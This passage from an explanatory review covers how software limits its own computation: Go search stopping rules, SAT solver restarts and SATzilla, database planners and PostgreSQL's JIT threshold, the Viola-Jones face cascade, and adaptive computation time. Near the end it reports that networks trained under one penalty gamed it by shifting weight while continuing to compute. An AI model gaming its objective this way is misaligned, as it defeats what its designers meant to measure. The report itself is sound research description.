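The stopping rule is a compiled control rule, but it exactly implements one part of the theory, the case in which the result of further simulations cannot change the decision. Baier and Winands report that Pachi already included the safe version of the rule, so a released program was using it by the early 2010s.

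### AlphaGo and later programs

In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional at full-size Go without a handicap. It also won 494 of 495 games against other programs, including Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi.

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search but added two neural networks. One estimated the chance of winning from a position, and the other, the policy network, estimated the probability that a strong player would choose each move. In each simulation AlphaGo picked the move with the highest total of average value so far plus a bonus proportional to P/(1 + n), where P is the policy network's probability and n is the number of times AlphaGo has tried the move. If one move has P = 0.4 and another, untried move has P = 0.001, the first needs 399 simulations before its bonus falls to that of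 the second. Most moves have a low P and therefore get almost no simulations.

This is another compiled control rule, and most of its selectivity comes from training done before the game. Russell was right that a Go program gains enormously by ignoring most moves, but AlphaGo did so without calculating the value of its simulations. The improvement was also much larger than any from better control of UCT. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, winning 64 percent of games is a lead of about 100 points, while winning 494 of 495 is a lead of more than 1,000.

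Against other programs, AlphaGo used a fixed 5 seconds per move. For matches, it had rules like Erica's. It searched during the opponent's turn, used most of its time in the middle game, and searched longer if the most-tried move did not have the highest value. Its successors used simpler rules. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for every move of its training games. In its 2018 matches, AlphaZero used one-twentieth of its remaining time on each move, the simplest of the methods Huang and colleagues had tested.

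Open-source programs that followed AlphaZero's design kept stopping rules. Leela Chess Zero's *Time management* (2018) explains that the chess program divides its time along a preset curve. One of its seven settings, futile-search-aversion, makes the program ignore moves that can no longer catch up with the favourite in the time left. Users had complained that the program spent almost no time on the opening and a lot on the endgame, the same pattern that made safe stopping useless by itself in Orego.

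In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2024) call KataGo the strongest open-source Go program of this type. It has a similar option, futileVisitsThreshold, which drops moves that cannot reach a set fraction of the simulations given to the favourite move. A user's test in *KataGo v1.8.0* set that fraction to 0.15. Adaptive stopping also works in smaller learned programs. In *Spending Thinking Time Wisely* (2022), a 9 × 9 program won 71 percent of games against GNU Go when it stopped its searches early, compared with 75 percent when it always ran 150 simulations.

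KataGo's sample settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, limits each search to 500 positions, including those kept from earlier turns. It halves the search after the opponent passes and cuts it to 40 percent when KataGo is almost certain to win. Both reductions are compiled control rules, but they are meant to shorten the wait for human opponents. The comments advise turning them off for controlled matches against other programs.

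## Logic solvers: predicting run time, restarting and picking an algorithm

Engineers use logic solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs for faults, and they rarely know in advance how long a solver will need. Around 2000, Horvitz returned to the control of computation, this time in solvers. There was more to gain there than in Go or Othello, because a run that starts badly can take thousands of times longer than a lucky one.

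A logic solver tackles the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which is to decide whether the variables in a formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. For example, a formula might require that "a or b", "not a or c" and "not b or not c" all hold. If the solver guesses that a is true, the second condition forces c to be true, and the third then forces b to be false. All three conditions hold, so the solver is finished. If the guess had led to a contradiction, the solver would have gone back and tried a as false.

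Planning, scheduling and hardware verification problems can be translated into SAT. But SAT is NP-hard, like exact inference in belief networks, and n variables have 2ⁿ combinations of values.

### Restarting an unlucky run

A solver's run time depends heavily on its first few guesses. If it gets an important variable wrong, it may try millions of combinations of the others before changing that guess. *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000) found that the run times of such solvers often have very long tails.

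Suppose a solver that makes some of its guesses at random solves a formula in 1 second with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes 1,000 seconds. Its average time is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 900.1 seconds. Restarting the solver with new random guesses after each second cuts the average to 10 seconds, because one attempt in ten succeeds. The restarts follow a fixed timer, so the program does no reasoning about its computation while it runs.

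For any cutoff T, in whole seconds, the average time is

E(T) = (T − Σ q(t)) / q(T), summing over t < T

where q(t) is the probability that a run finishes within t seconds. In the example, T = 1 gives 1/0.1 = 10 seconds and T = 2 gives 1.9/0.1 = 19, so waiting one second too long almost doubles the time.

An ideal controller that detected a bad run immediately would need only 1 second. The metareasoning gap, the difference in run time between never restarting and ideal control, is therefore 899.1 seconds. The timer saves 890.1 of those seconds, so run-time reasoning could save at most 9 more.

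Restarting helps only if the delay comes from bad luck. *Dynamic Restart Policies* (Kautz, Horvitz and colleagues, 2002) gives an example in which some problems always take 10 steps and others always take 100. A program that restarts every 10 steps will never solve the second kind.

### Predicting whether a run will be long

In *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems* (2001; online 2013), Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues tried to predict from a solver's early behaviour whether a run would be long. Their test problem was a 34-by-34 grid in which each of 34 colours must appear once in every row and column. They erased 380 of the 1,156 cells, and the solver had to fill them in.

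They ran a solver written for these puzzles 5,000 times on the same grid, with different random guesses each time. The solver recorded 18 features at each of its first 1,000 choice points, the moments when it has to guess. These included the number of times it had backtracked, the depth of its search and how evenly the empty cells were spread over the rows and columns. The researchers summarised the features as 135 variables, such as averages, minimums and rates of change. They trained a decision tree on 4,000 of the runs to predict whether a run would take more or less time than the median, and tested it on the other 1,000.

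They repeated the experiment on other grids and with Satz-Rand, a general SAT solver given the same kind of puzzle translated into logic.

| Solver and problem | Accuracy of the learned model | Accuracy without observing the run |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle solver, first grid | 96.3% | 48.9% |
| Puzzle solver, average of ten more grids | 81.2% | 49.7% |
| Puzzle solver, a new grid for each run | 71.5% | 53.9% |
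| Satz-Rand, one grid | 60.3% | 51.7% |
| Satz-Rand, a new grid for each run | 71.5% | 52.6% |

The best model relied on features specific to these puzzles, such as the spread of empty cells. Horvitz and colleagues thought the lack of such features explained why Satz-Rand's run times were harder to predict. Generating each dataset for the puzzle solver also took about five days. A general solver receives many kinds of formulas, often new ones, so its developers could not easily repeat this work for each kind.

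A prediction does not have to be very accurate to be useful. In the earlier example, suppose the program looks at each run after 0.2 seconds, restarts if it predicts a long run, and otherwise waits until the 1-second cutoff. If its predictions are always right, the average time falls from 10 seconds to 2.8, because there are on average nine bad attempts of 0.2 seconds each and one good attempt of 1 second. If they are right 75 percent of the time for both long and short runs, each attempt lasts 0.44 seconds on average and succeeds with probability 0.075, so the average time is 5.9 seconds. If they are right less than about 56 percent of the time, the program would be faster using only the 1-second cutoff.

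Horvitz and colleagues made a similar calculation for the first grid. With the best fixed cutoff, a solution took 38,000 steps on average, while a policy based on observing each run for 1,000 steps took at most 27,000. They expected a better choice of cutoff to make the policy about ten times faster still.

### Measured gains from dynamic restarts

Kautz and colleagues tested the method the following year on four kinds of problem, giving the solver a new problem for each run. The figures are average steps to a solution, except in the first row, which gives the median.

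| Policy | Colour grids, puzzle solver | Colour grids, Satz-Rand | Graph colouring | Delivery planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restarts | 69,046 | 48,244 | 39,598 | 25,255 |
| Best fixed cutoff | 6,534 | 12,551 | 13,894 | 6,402 |
| Prediction, then cutoff | 3,295 | 8,962 | 9,499 | 5,099 |

The best fixed cutoff already used about 3 to 11 times fewer steps than the median run without restarts. Prediction reduced the remaining steps by a further 20 to 50 percent, based on the numbers in the paper's table, though its text gives 40 to 65 percent. Both are far below the tenfold improvement anticipated in the 2001 paper for its single grid.

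Watching a run takes time, and the best policy watched each one for only 10 choice points. Predictions were much more accurate after 100 choice points, but the program would have had to spend the extra time on every run, including those it abandoned.

Using the predictions well was also difficult. One version predicted whether a run was short or long, then applied the cutoff that would have been best if all runs were of that type. With this version, the puzzle solver took 17,617 steps on the colour grids, almost three times as many as with the best fixed cutoff, because it spent too long on runs it should have abandoned.

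The 2001 paper also describes an explicit controller that would restart whenever the expected time left in the current run exceeded the expected time of a new one. But Kautz and colleagues tested a compiled control rule instead. They learned the decision tree and calculated the cutoff for each branch before the test, so the program only had to look up the cutoff.

Most users need to solve one particular formula, not whichever formula in a series is easiest. Each failed run is then evidence that the formula is hard, which changes the best cutoff. *Hardness-Aware Restart Policies*, by Ruan, Horvitz and Kautz, extended the method to this case by updating the probability that the formula is hard after each failed run.

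### What widely used solvers adopted

Solver developers took up restarts quickly, but with much simpler rules, such as restarting after a fixed number of conflicts. A conflict is a point at which the solver's guesses contradict each other. According to *Towards Ultra Rapid Restarts* (2014), zChaff restarted every 700 conflicts, BerkMin every 550 and Siege every 16,000.

The best interval varies from one formula to another, and a solver's developers cannot know it in advance. In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman had published a sequence of run lengths for this situation:

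1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The developer multiplies these numbers by a fixed unit, such as 100 conflicts. The first 15 runs are eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so the sequence spends the same total time on each length. Luby and colleagues proved that its average time is within a logarithmic factor of the average time with the best fixed cutoff, and that no other sequence chosen without knowledge of the run times can beat it by more than a constant factor.

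With a unit of 1 second, the sequence would solve the example formula in about 17 seconds on average. The best cutoff would take 10 seconds, but with the sequence the program needs no information about the formula. In experiments by Kautz and colleagues, the sequence took two to three times as many steps as the best fixed cutoff.

*Restart Strategy Selection using Machine Learning Techniques* (2009) lists MiniSat 2.1 and TiniSat among the solvers that used Luby's sequence, but notes that the proof does not directly apply to them. These solvers use conflict-driven clause learning: after each contradiction, they add a condition to the formula that rules out the guesses responsible. They keep these conditions when they restart, so they don't lose most of their work. Satz-Rand, the SAT solver in Horvitz's experiments, did not learn in this way.

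Glucose, a solver by Gilles Audemard and Laurent Simon, introduced a restart rule that responds to the solver's progress. Glucose scores each learned condition by the number of separate guesses it involves, where lower is better, and restarts when recent scores are worse than the long-run average. Biere and Fröhlich (2015) developed a version that uses moving averages and found that it improved their solver Lingeling.

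*AutoSAT* (2024) reports that most solvers have switched from Luby's sequence to rules like Glucose's, and that a solver essentially needs such a rule to win the main competition. Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft Research, where Horvitz worked, has also adopted a rule like Glucose's. A change in Libre-Chip's copy of the Z3 code makes a moving-average rule the default, with a margin of 1.1. If the long-run average score is 7, the solver restarts when the recent average goes above 7.7.

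These are compiled control rules. They react to what happens during the run, as Horvitz wanted, but they compare two averages and do not estimate how much time the run still needs. They also take very little code. The organisers of the SAT Competition (2013) listed Luby restarts among recent advances that each required changing fewer than ten lines.

### SATzilla: predicting which solver will be fastest

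A solver that is slow on one formula may be the fastest on another. Most users choose the solver with the best average performance, which *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2008, put online in 2011) calls the "winner-take-all" approach. The program described in the paper, also called SATzilla, instead picks a solver for each formula. Database planners similarly choose a method for answering each query.

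SATzilla first runs one or two solvers for a few seconds, in case the formula is easy. One solver finished 47.7 percent of handmade competition problems within 5 seconds. If the formula is still unsolved, SATzilla calculates up to 48 features, including the number of variables, the ratio of conditions to variables, and how often each variable appears. Some features, such as how far a simple search gets in one second, come from short trial runs.

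It then predicts each solver's run time from these features. The researchers ran seven solvers on several thousand formulas from earlier competitions, stopping each run after 1,200 seconds. For each solver they fitted a formula of the form

log(run time) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

where each φ is a feature or a product of two features, and the weights w are the ones that best fit the training runs. The logarithm keeps a few very long runs from dominating the fit. If the prediction is 2.1 for one solver and 1.4 for another, in base 10, their predicted times are about 126 and 25 seconds, and SATzilla runs the second.

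Nobody knows how long the runs that reached the time limit would have taken. Xu and colleagues used the model to estimate each one's full length, given that it exceeded the limit, then refitted the model with these estimates and repeated both steps until the estimates settled. Ignoring these runs, or counting them as 1,200 seconds, made the predictions significantly worse.

SATzilla is closer to explicit metareasoning than any of the restart rules in widely used solvers. It uses features of the current formula and weights fitted in advance to estimate how long each of its solvers would take, then runs the one with the shortest estimate. It can compare them on time alone because solving the formula is worth the same whichever solver does it. It chooses only once, and reconsiders only if the chosen solver crashes.

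SATzilla's overhead was much larger than that of a restart rule. Calculating the features took an average of 3.0 seconds for random formulas, 4.2 for handmade ones and 14.4 for industrial ones, which come from applications such as verification. For some industrial formulas it would have taken up to 1,200 seconds, the whole time limit. SATzilla therefore stopped the calculation after 60 seconds and used a default solver instead, which happened for 19 percent of the industrial formulas. An average of 14 seconds is acceptable when the best single solver averages more than 300, but it is far too long for a formula that can be solved in a tenth of a second. For this reason, SATzilla briefly tries to solve each formula before calculating its features.

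In the 2007 SAT Competition, SATzilla faced more than 30 solvers in each category and won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze. In the researchers' own tests, it saved more time than it spent computing features. Even with that time counted, it was more than three times as fast as the best of its component solvers on random formulas, took about 45 percent less time on handmade formulas and was more than 23 percent faster on industrial ones. SATzilla did not enter the competition's industrial category because the team ran out of time and was limited to three entries, so they built and tested the industrial version afterwards.

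"Industrial" is a benchmark category, so these figures are not evidence that companies used SATzilla. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (Nikolić, 2011) acknowledges that SATzilla regularly won competition categories, but describes it as "a rather complex machinery not easy to understand, reimplement or modify". The paper's alternative finds the training formulas most similar to the new one and runs the solver that did best on them.

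### How the competition rules changed

Xu and colleagues' entries used solvers that other people had written, and the organisers came to see this as a problem. In 2013 the organisers limited most tracks to programs with at most two solving engines and moved larger portfolios to a single open track.

The rules of *SAT Race 2019* (2019) barred any combination of solvers by different groups. The organisers said that research on algorithm selection was useful but "not the focus" of the competition, and that they wanted people to write new solvers because the vast majority of entries were modifications of MiniSat. The current *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* still ban pure portfolios, except in the Cloud track for large distributed systems.

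The ban made algorithm selection less visible. Competition results help users decide which solver to adopt, but since 2019 the main results have not shown how well a selector would perform. Accounts of earlier progress can also omit selectors. The developers of Kissat, a leading solver, excluded portfolios from their chart of past winners, as they explain in *Winners of the SAT Competition from 2002*.

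Algorithm selection could still save time after the ban. Bach, Iser and Böhm (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of k-Portfolios of Recent SAT Solvers*, counted how many formulas each entrant solved fastest. No solver was fastest on more than 46 of the 316 formulas solved in 2020, or on more than 25 of the 325 solved in 2021. The best pair of solvers in 2021 consisted of the entrants that had finished tenth and thirteenth. These counts do not show how much time a real selector would save, because some wins may have been by a fraction of a second and no selector predicts perfectly.

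The ban is also specific to this competition. The MiniZinc Challenge (2026), for solvers of a broader range of constraint problems, allows portfolios in its open class.

### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists AE-Kissat-MAB as the winner of the main track, with 327 of 400 formulas solved. MAB stands for multi-armed bandit, the gambling problem behind UCT. At each restart, earlier Kissat-MAB solvers used a bandit rule to pick one of two methods for choosing the next variable to guess. This puts a small amount of algorithm selection inside a single solver, as a compiled control rule.

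With many processors, a program can avoid predicting which solver will be fastest by running a portfolio of different solvers at once and taking the first answer. Parallel solvers have done this for years, but the winner of the 2025 parallel track gave up most of the variety. MallobSat, by Dominik Schreiber, Niccolò Rigi-Luperti and Armin Biere, runs many nearly identical copies of a solver that share the conditions they learn. *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025), from Schreiber's research group SAtRes, explains that "naps" in the title of the solver description stands for "not a portfolio solver".

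The group's *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) gives the next year's results. A combination of Kissat and Satsuma, a program that removes symmetries from the formula before the search begins, won the main track. It solved 276 formulas on one processor core within 5,000 seconds each. A version of Mallob that also used Satsuma solved 300 on 32 cores within 1,000 seconds each, and 301 on 800 cores within 200 seconds each.

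Amazon Web Services provides the computers for the parallel track. Codel and colleagues report that the company values research on parallel and cloud solvers and intends to support future competitions.

SATzilla needed experts to define the features it used to choose a solver, and newer methods try to remove that step. *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (2026) replaces those features with numerical representations of a problem's text, while *Synthesizing Feature Extractors* (2026) has AI agents write the programs that calculate the features.

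AI agents can also improve the solver itself. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes SATLUTION, a system that repeatedly rewrites a solver's code and keeps what works. Its best solvers, developed on the 2024 competition's formulas, solved more of the 2025 formulas in less time than the human-written winners. SATLUTION reasons about how to compute before the solver runs, so users receive the result as ordinary code.

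The organisers responded much as they had responded to portfolios. The 2026 competition's *Competition Tracks* put AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in separate categories, where they can win their own award but not the regular prizes.

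## Databases and Windows: everyday software that limits its own computation

Few people run a logic solver, but most use databases many times a day, such as when a shop's website looks up an order. A database often has thousands or millions of ways to find the same data, and comparing them takes time. Its developers can use any method of control that saves more time than it takes, so databases are a good test of whether control of computation reached ordinary users wherever it took little computation.

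A query specifies which data the user wants but not how to find them. To list the customers in Leeds who bought a certain book, the database could find the Leeds customers first and then look through their orders, or find everyone who bought the book and then check their addresses. The planner, also called the optimizer, uses statistics about the tables to estimate how much work such plans would take, and the database runs the one with the lowest estimate among those the planner considers. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot slow queries affected by query optimizer timeout* gives worst-case counts of 1,728 possible plans for a query that joins three tables, 82,944 for four tables, and more than 358 million for six.

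Choosing a query plan is a form of metareasoning close to the explicit kind, as SATzilla's choice of solver was. The database's planner estimates how much work each plan it considers would take for the current query. Databases have done this for decades, so this part of the idea did reach mass-market software.

But planning also takes time, so the database needs a rule for when to stop planning. Horvitz described this regress, and database developers dealt with it much as he did, by making the stopping rule very simple.

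### When to stop planning

A planner can skip some plans without risk. *Extensible Query Optimizers in Practice* (2024) gives an example with two tables, A with 100 rows and B with 1,000, whose join has 800 rows. The database can load one table into memory and look up each row of the other. This step costs three times the rows of the loaded table, plus the rows of the other table, plus the rows of the result. Loading A costs 300 + 1,000 + 800 = 2,100, and reading both tables adds 1,100, for a total of 3,200. Loading B costs 3,900 even without the cost of reading the tables, which already exceeds 3,200, so the planner drops that plan.

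As in alpha-beta search, the saving depends on the order in which the planner considers plans. If it had started with B, it would have had to work out both plans in full. Developers can therefore give each step a preset score, called its promise, and the planner tries the steps with the highest scores first. Developers can also switch off some of the planner's rules for complicated queries, at the risk of missing the best plan.

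Microsoft's SQL Server plans queries in stages. According to Packt's *Understanding the query optimization workflow*, it first checks whether the query has a trivial plan, then goes through up to three phases, each applying more rules than the last. It can stop early if it has a good enough plan, and it records this as the reason for stopping.

Otherwise, SQL Server's query optimizer may reach a time-out, which it measures in tasks rather than seconds, much as a SAT solver counts conflicts between restarts. Microsoft puts the limit at over half a million tasks in current versions. When the optimizer reaches the limit, it uses the best plan it has found so far. On one system described in *What Do Optimizer Timeouts Really Mean In SQL Server Query Plans?*, the optimizer took at most 61 milliseconds to plan each query that timed out.

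Microsoft explains that the optimizer may also lower its limit on further tasks during the search, once it has found a plan that looks relatively efficient. The theory supports this, because more planning can never save more time than the current plan would take. Another second of planning is a waste if that plan will take 20 milliseconds, but if it will take an hour, even a 1 percent chance of halving that time justifies the extra second, since the expected saving is 18 seconds.

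This rule relies on the optimizer's own estimates, which can be wrong. If the optimizer estimates that a table will return ten rows and it returns ten million, a very slow plan looks fast and the search may end too soon. Microsoft names such underestimates as a possible cause of time-outs on simple queries.

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, limits its planning for large queries. It normally searches the possible join orders exhaustively, but by default it switches to a randomised planner for queries that combine 12 or more tables. The randomised planner starts with a pool of random join orders, estimates how fast each would run, combines parts of the faster ones into new orders, and discards the slowest. The reason for the threshold, according to postgresqlco.nf, a guide to PostgreSQL's settings, is that exhaustive search for a large query often takes longer than the time lost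 by running a worse plan.

That is true on average but not for every query. A 12-table query that takes a millisecond and one that takes an hour both get the randomised planner, although for the second, several minutes of searching for a better plan could save more time than it takes. The number of tables determines how hard the planning is, but it is a poor guide to how much time a better plan would save.

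### A threshold for compiling queries

PostgreSQL has a second threshold that does account for how long a query will take. A query usually includes small calculations, such as checking whether a date falls in a certain month, and PostgreSQL normally interprets these step by step for every row. Just-in-time (JIT) compilation first translates them into machine code. Each row then takes less time to process, but the first row can't be processed until compilation finishes.

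PostgreSQL's *When to JIT?* explains that the database compiles a query if the planner's estimated cost for the whole query exceeds a threshold, which is 100,000 by default in the planner's own units. Above 500,000, the compiler also takes extra time to make the code faster.

If compiling takes 50 milliseconds and cuts a query's running time by 20 percent, the value of compiling is 20 percent of the original running time minus 50 milliseconds.

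| Query | Time without compiling | Time saved | Time to compile | Value of compiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 ms | 20 ms | 50 ms | −30 ms |
| Medium | 250 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms | 0 |
| Long | 2,000 ms | 400 ms | 50 ms | 350 ms |
| Long, with much more code | 2,000 ms | 400 ms | 900 ms | −500 ms |

If each unit of estimated cost takes 0.0025 milliseconds on this server, the break-even time of 250 milliseconds corresponds to a threshold of 100,000. The threshold is a compiled control rule that gives the right answer in the first three rows with almost no computation. It is wrong in the last row because it ignores how long compiling will take. Administrators often split a large table into partitions, such as one for each month, and PostgreSQL may compile nearly the same code again for every partition.

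The documentation gives an example of a query far below the threshold. Summing one column of a small table took 0.4 milliseconds normally and 7.4 milliseconds when the threshold was lowered to force compilation. Compiling took 7.1 of the 7.4 milliseconds.

### When the cost estimate is wrong

The rule also fails when the estimated cost is badly wrong. In *BUG #16223*, Schwaderer reported that a query had slowed from 4 to 150 milliseconds between PostgreSQL 11 and PostgreSQL 12, the first version with JIT on by default. Another user ran Schwaderer's test query with JIT on, and it took 733 milliseconds, 732 of which were spent compiling.

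Freund (2020), a PostgreSQL developer, traced the problem to a function in the query. The function returned one row, but its security setting prevented the planner from looking inside it, so the planner used its default guess of 1,000 rows. The query also contained a subquery that had to run once per row, at an estimated cost of 17,494 each time. The estimated total was about 17.5 million, 175 times the threshold, so PostgreSQL compiled the query with every optimisation, although the subquery ran only once. When Freund removed the security setting from a similar two-row version, the estimate fell to 17 and PostgreSQL did not compile it. He warned that the test query was artificial and that estimates this far off would cause all sorts of odd behaviour.

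An explicit controller given the same estimate would have made the same mistake. At the rates in the example above, a cost of 17.5 million means about 44 seconds of work. Compiling would save almost 9 seconds and take less than one, so the EVC formula would strongly favour compiling.

A better rule would be to start every query without compiling and call the compiler only if the query was still running after, for example, a quarter of a second. The test query would have finished in less than two milliseconds, without being compiled. But PostgreSQL decides whether to compile when it plans the query, before it has seen any rows.

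Hadjibagheri's *Cascade of doom* describes a failure that affected far more people. The UK's coronavirus dashboard received 45 to 50 million hits a day in 2021. Two weeks after its database moved to PostgreSQL 14, up to half of the requests to one of its data services were failing. On 31 October Hadjibagheri had to turn off 70 percent of the servers to reduce the load on the database and get the day's figures out on time. Microsoft's database team suggested a test query, which took 912 milliseconds with just-in-time (JIT) compilation and 0.4 milliseconds without it. He turned JIT off, and the load on the processors fell sharply. He does not give the planner's cost estimate for the test query, so the cause may have been a bad estimate, an unusually long compilation, or both.

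He also tried JIT on the kind of query it is meant for, an analysis of three months of data. The query took 12.75 seconds with JIT and 13.02 without, a saving of 2 percent. Other analytical queries gain more, but this gain was small relative to the risk.

In *Change default of jit to off*, Fennema-Nio proposed in January 2026 that JIT be off by default. Most of the developers who replied agreed, but Euler Taveira suggested raising the thresholds instead, since people who run large analytical queries might not notice the change. Pierre Ducroquet wanted to turn JIT off only for the code that unpacks each row, which he blamed for the longest compilations. Fennema-Nio then tested queries over many partitions with that part already off. One took 40.3 seconds with JIT and 0.7 seconds without it. Freund thought better cost estimates would not be enough, and that the most important improvement would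 be to store compiled code for reuse, so that queries would not have to be compiled on every run.

In April, Vondra (2026, *jit*) turned PostgreSQL's JIT compilation off by default. He explained that the old rule, which compiled a query when its estimated cost passed a threshold, was simple partly because PostgreSQL has no reliable estimate of how long compilation will take. Adding a few rows to a table could push a query just over the threshold and suddenly make it much slower. The largest cloud providers had already turned JIT off. PostgreSQL 19, released on 19 November 2026, is the first version with the new default, and its release notes (PostgreSQL, 2026) call the old rule "unreliable". The thresholds still apply if an administrator turns JIT on.

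PostgreSQL's developers replaced a compiled control rule with a fixed policy because the rule's inputs were too unreliable and its mistakes were lopsided. Wrongly using just-in-time (JIT) compilation could make a fast query take a thousand times longer, and this mostly harmed people who had never chosen to use JIT. Metareasoning overhead was not a reason for the change, since comparing two numbers takes almost no time.

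### Horvitz at Microsoft: computing in idle time

A database has to limit its planning because someone is waiting for the answer, but computation time matters much less when nobody is waiting. Horvitz (2001), in *Principles and applications of continual computation*, proposed using idle time to work on problems a computer is likely to face next. He had introduced the idea four years earlier, with diagnostic reasoning as his example.

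Suppose a computer has 12 idle seconds, and the user's next request has a 60 percent chance of being a task that takes 10 seconds and a 30 percent chance of being one that takes 4. Without preparation, the expected wait is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.2 seconds. Each idle second spent on the first task reduces the expected wait by 0.6 seconds, and each second spent on the other reduces it by 0.3. The computer should therefore finish the more likely task first and spend its last 2 seconds on the other, which reduces the expected wait to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 seconds.

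This calculation needs only the probabilities of the tasks, because computing on an idle machine delays almost nothing else. It becomes harder when partial results are useful. The first few seconds on a less likely task may then be worth more than the last few on a more likely one, so the program also needs a performance profile for each task. Horvitz's 1997 paper, *Models of Continual Computation*, also considers taking time away from the current problem to prepare for future ones, in which case the program must again account for delay.

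Windows has features that resemble continual computation. Windows XP, released in 2001, records which data a program reads as it starts and loads that data together the next time. Windows Vista, released in 2007 and unrelated to the Shuttle program of the same name, added SuperFetch, which uses past usage to load programs into memory before the user opens them. But the resemblance alone does not show that these features came from Horvitz's research. He does not mention Windows in the abstracts of the 1997 and 2001 papers, and operating-systems researchers had already studied how to predict which data a program would need.

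Microsoft did use part of another Horvitz project, Lumiere, a prototype that used a belief network to infer from a person's actions what she was trying to do and whether she needed help. It weighed the expected benefit of offering help against the disruption it would cause, much as Vista's designers weighed the value of a display against the time needed to read it.

The Office Assistant, the animated character in Office 97, grew out of this work, but Microsoft left out most of the user model. The product used Bayesian methods to interpret the questions people typed. Simpler rules determined when it offered unrequested advice, and it kept no lasting profile of each user's skills. Even the full Lumiere model would have controlled when the program interrupted the user, not how much it computed.

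## Image classifiers and neural networks that stop early

Face detection is a clearer case of mass-market software that varies its own computation. A face detector has to check every place and size at which a face could appear. A single photograph can have more than half a million of these overlapping windows, and nearly all of them contain no face. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) tested their detector on 130 photographs, where it checked about 148,000 windows for every face.

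### A cascade of cheap tests

The detector's features are differences in brightness between neighbouring rectangles. One compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, which are usually lighter, and another compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose. A window of 24 by 24 pixels has more than 180,000 possible features, and a learning algorithm called AdaBoost picks the few that best separate faces from everything else.

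A single classifier with 200 features found 95 percent of the faces and wrongly accepted only one window in 14,084, but it took 0.7 seconds to scan a small image. Adding features would have made it more accurate but slower.

Viola and Jones divided face detection into a cascade of 38 stages, each a small classifier. The program drops a window of the image as soon as it fails a stage, and reports a face only if the window passes all of them. The first five stages use 1, 10, 25, 25 and 50 features, and the whole cascade uses 6,061. On the test photographs, the program calculated an average of 10 features per window.

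To see how the average can be so low, suppose half of all windows pass the first stage and a fifth of the windows that reach each later stage pass it. The expected number of features computed per window over the first five stages is then 1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 25 + 0.02 × 25 + 0.004 × 50, or about 9. The other 33 stages add very little because so few windows reach them.

The program cannot recover a face that it drops by mistake. If each of 38 stages kept 99 percent of the faces, and the stages made mistakes independently, the cascade would find 68 percent of the faces. At 99.9 percent per stage, it would find 96 percent. Viola and Jones therefore set each threshold so that a stage would miss almost no faces, even if it let through many windows without one. They could tune a two-feature classifier, which ran in about 60 processor instructions, to pass every face in a validation set while rejecting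 60 percent of the other windows.

The finished detector processed 15 images a second on a 700 MHz PC. It was about as accurate as the fastest earlier system and about 15 times faster.

The cascade is a compiled control rule. It has almost no metareasoning overhead because it uses the same score to judge whether a window contains a face and to decide whether to continue. Viola and Jones considered choosing the stages, features and thresholds together to minimise the expected number of features, but called this "a tremendously difficult problem". Instead, they set a target for each stage and added features until the stage met it.

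Many people used the method without knowing it. According to Apple, the first version of CIDetector, its face detection tool for app developers, was based on the Viola-Jones algorithm, and Apple's own apps, including Photos, used it too. Apple started using deep learning for face detection in iOS 10, released in 2016.

### Networks that learn when to halt

The neural networks used in deep learning pass their input through many layers of arithmetic. A standard network does the same amount of arithmetic for every input of a given size, so it follows a fixed policy. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) described a way for a network to learn how long to compute.

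A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates its internal state after each item. Adaptive computation time (ACT) lets it make several updates before it moves to the next item. After every update, an extra output called the halting unit produces a number between 0 and 1, and the network moves on when these numbers add up to 0.99.

Suppose the halting unit produces 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 over three updates. The total passes 0.99 at the third update, so the network stops there and outputs a weighted average of the three intermediate outputs. The weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, with the last reduced from 0.4 so that they sum to 1.

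Without a penalty for time, the network would compute for as long as possible to avoid errors. Graves therefore trained it to minimise

error + τ · (N + R)

where N is the number of updates, R is the weight left for the last one, and τ is the time penalty. In the example, N + R is 3.2. Training works by small adjustments, so it cannot directly reduce N, which is always a whole number. But it can shrink R by raising the first two halting values, until the network needs only two updates.

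When Graves instead penalised the average number of updates, weighted by their halting probabilities, the networks learned to keep the penalty small by giving the first update nearly all the weight, then continuing to compute. They made the numbers from the last update so large that these dominated the output despite their low weight.

The halting unit is a compiled control rule, because training fixes it before anyone uses the network. The penalty τ resembles the one for delay in Horvitz's formula, but it affects the network only during training. Graves had to choose τ by hand for each task, and the results were sensitive to the choice.

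He tested ACT on four artificial tasks and one real one. The table shows the share of sequences in which the network made any mistake, for three of the artificial tasks.

| Task | Error without ACT | Error with ACT, at suitable penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Parity: decide whether a list contains an odd number of ones | almost 40% | below 5% |
| Logic: apply up to ten logical operations in a row | about 20% | almost 0% |
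| Sorting up to 15 numbers | about 12% | about 6% |

Random guessing would give an error of 50 percent on parity. On the fourth artificial task, adding as many as five numbers, the networks with ACT made no mistakes at any penalty Graves tried, and the most efficient ones took about one step per digit. In sorting, the best networks improved on those without ACT but did roughly nine times as much computation.

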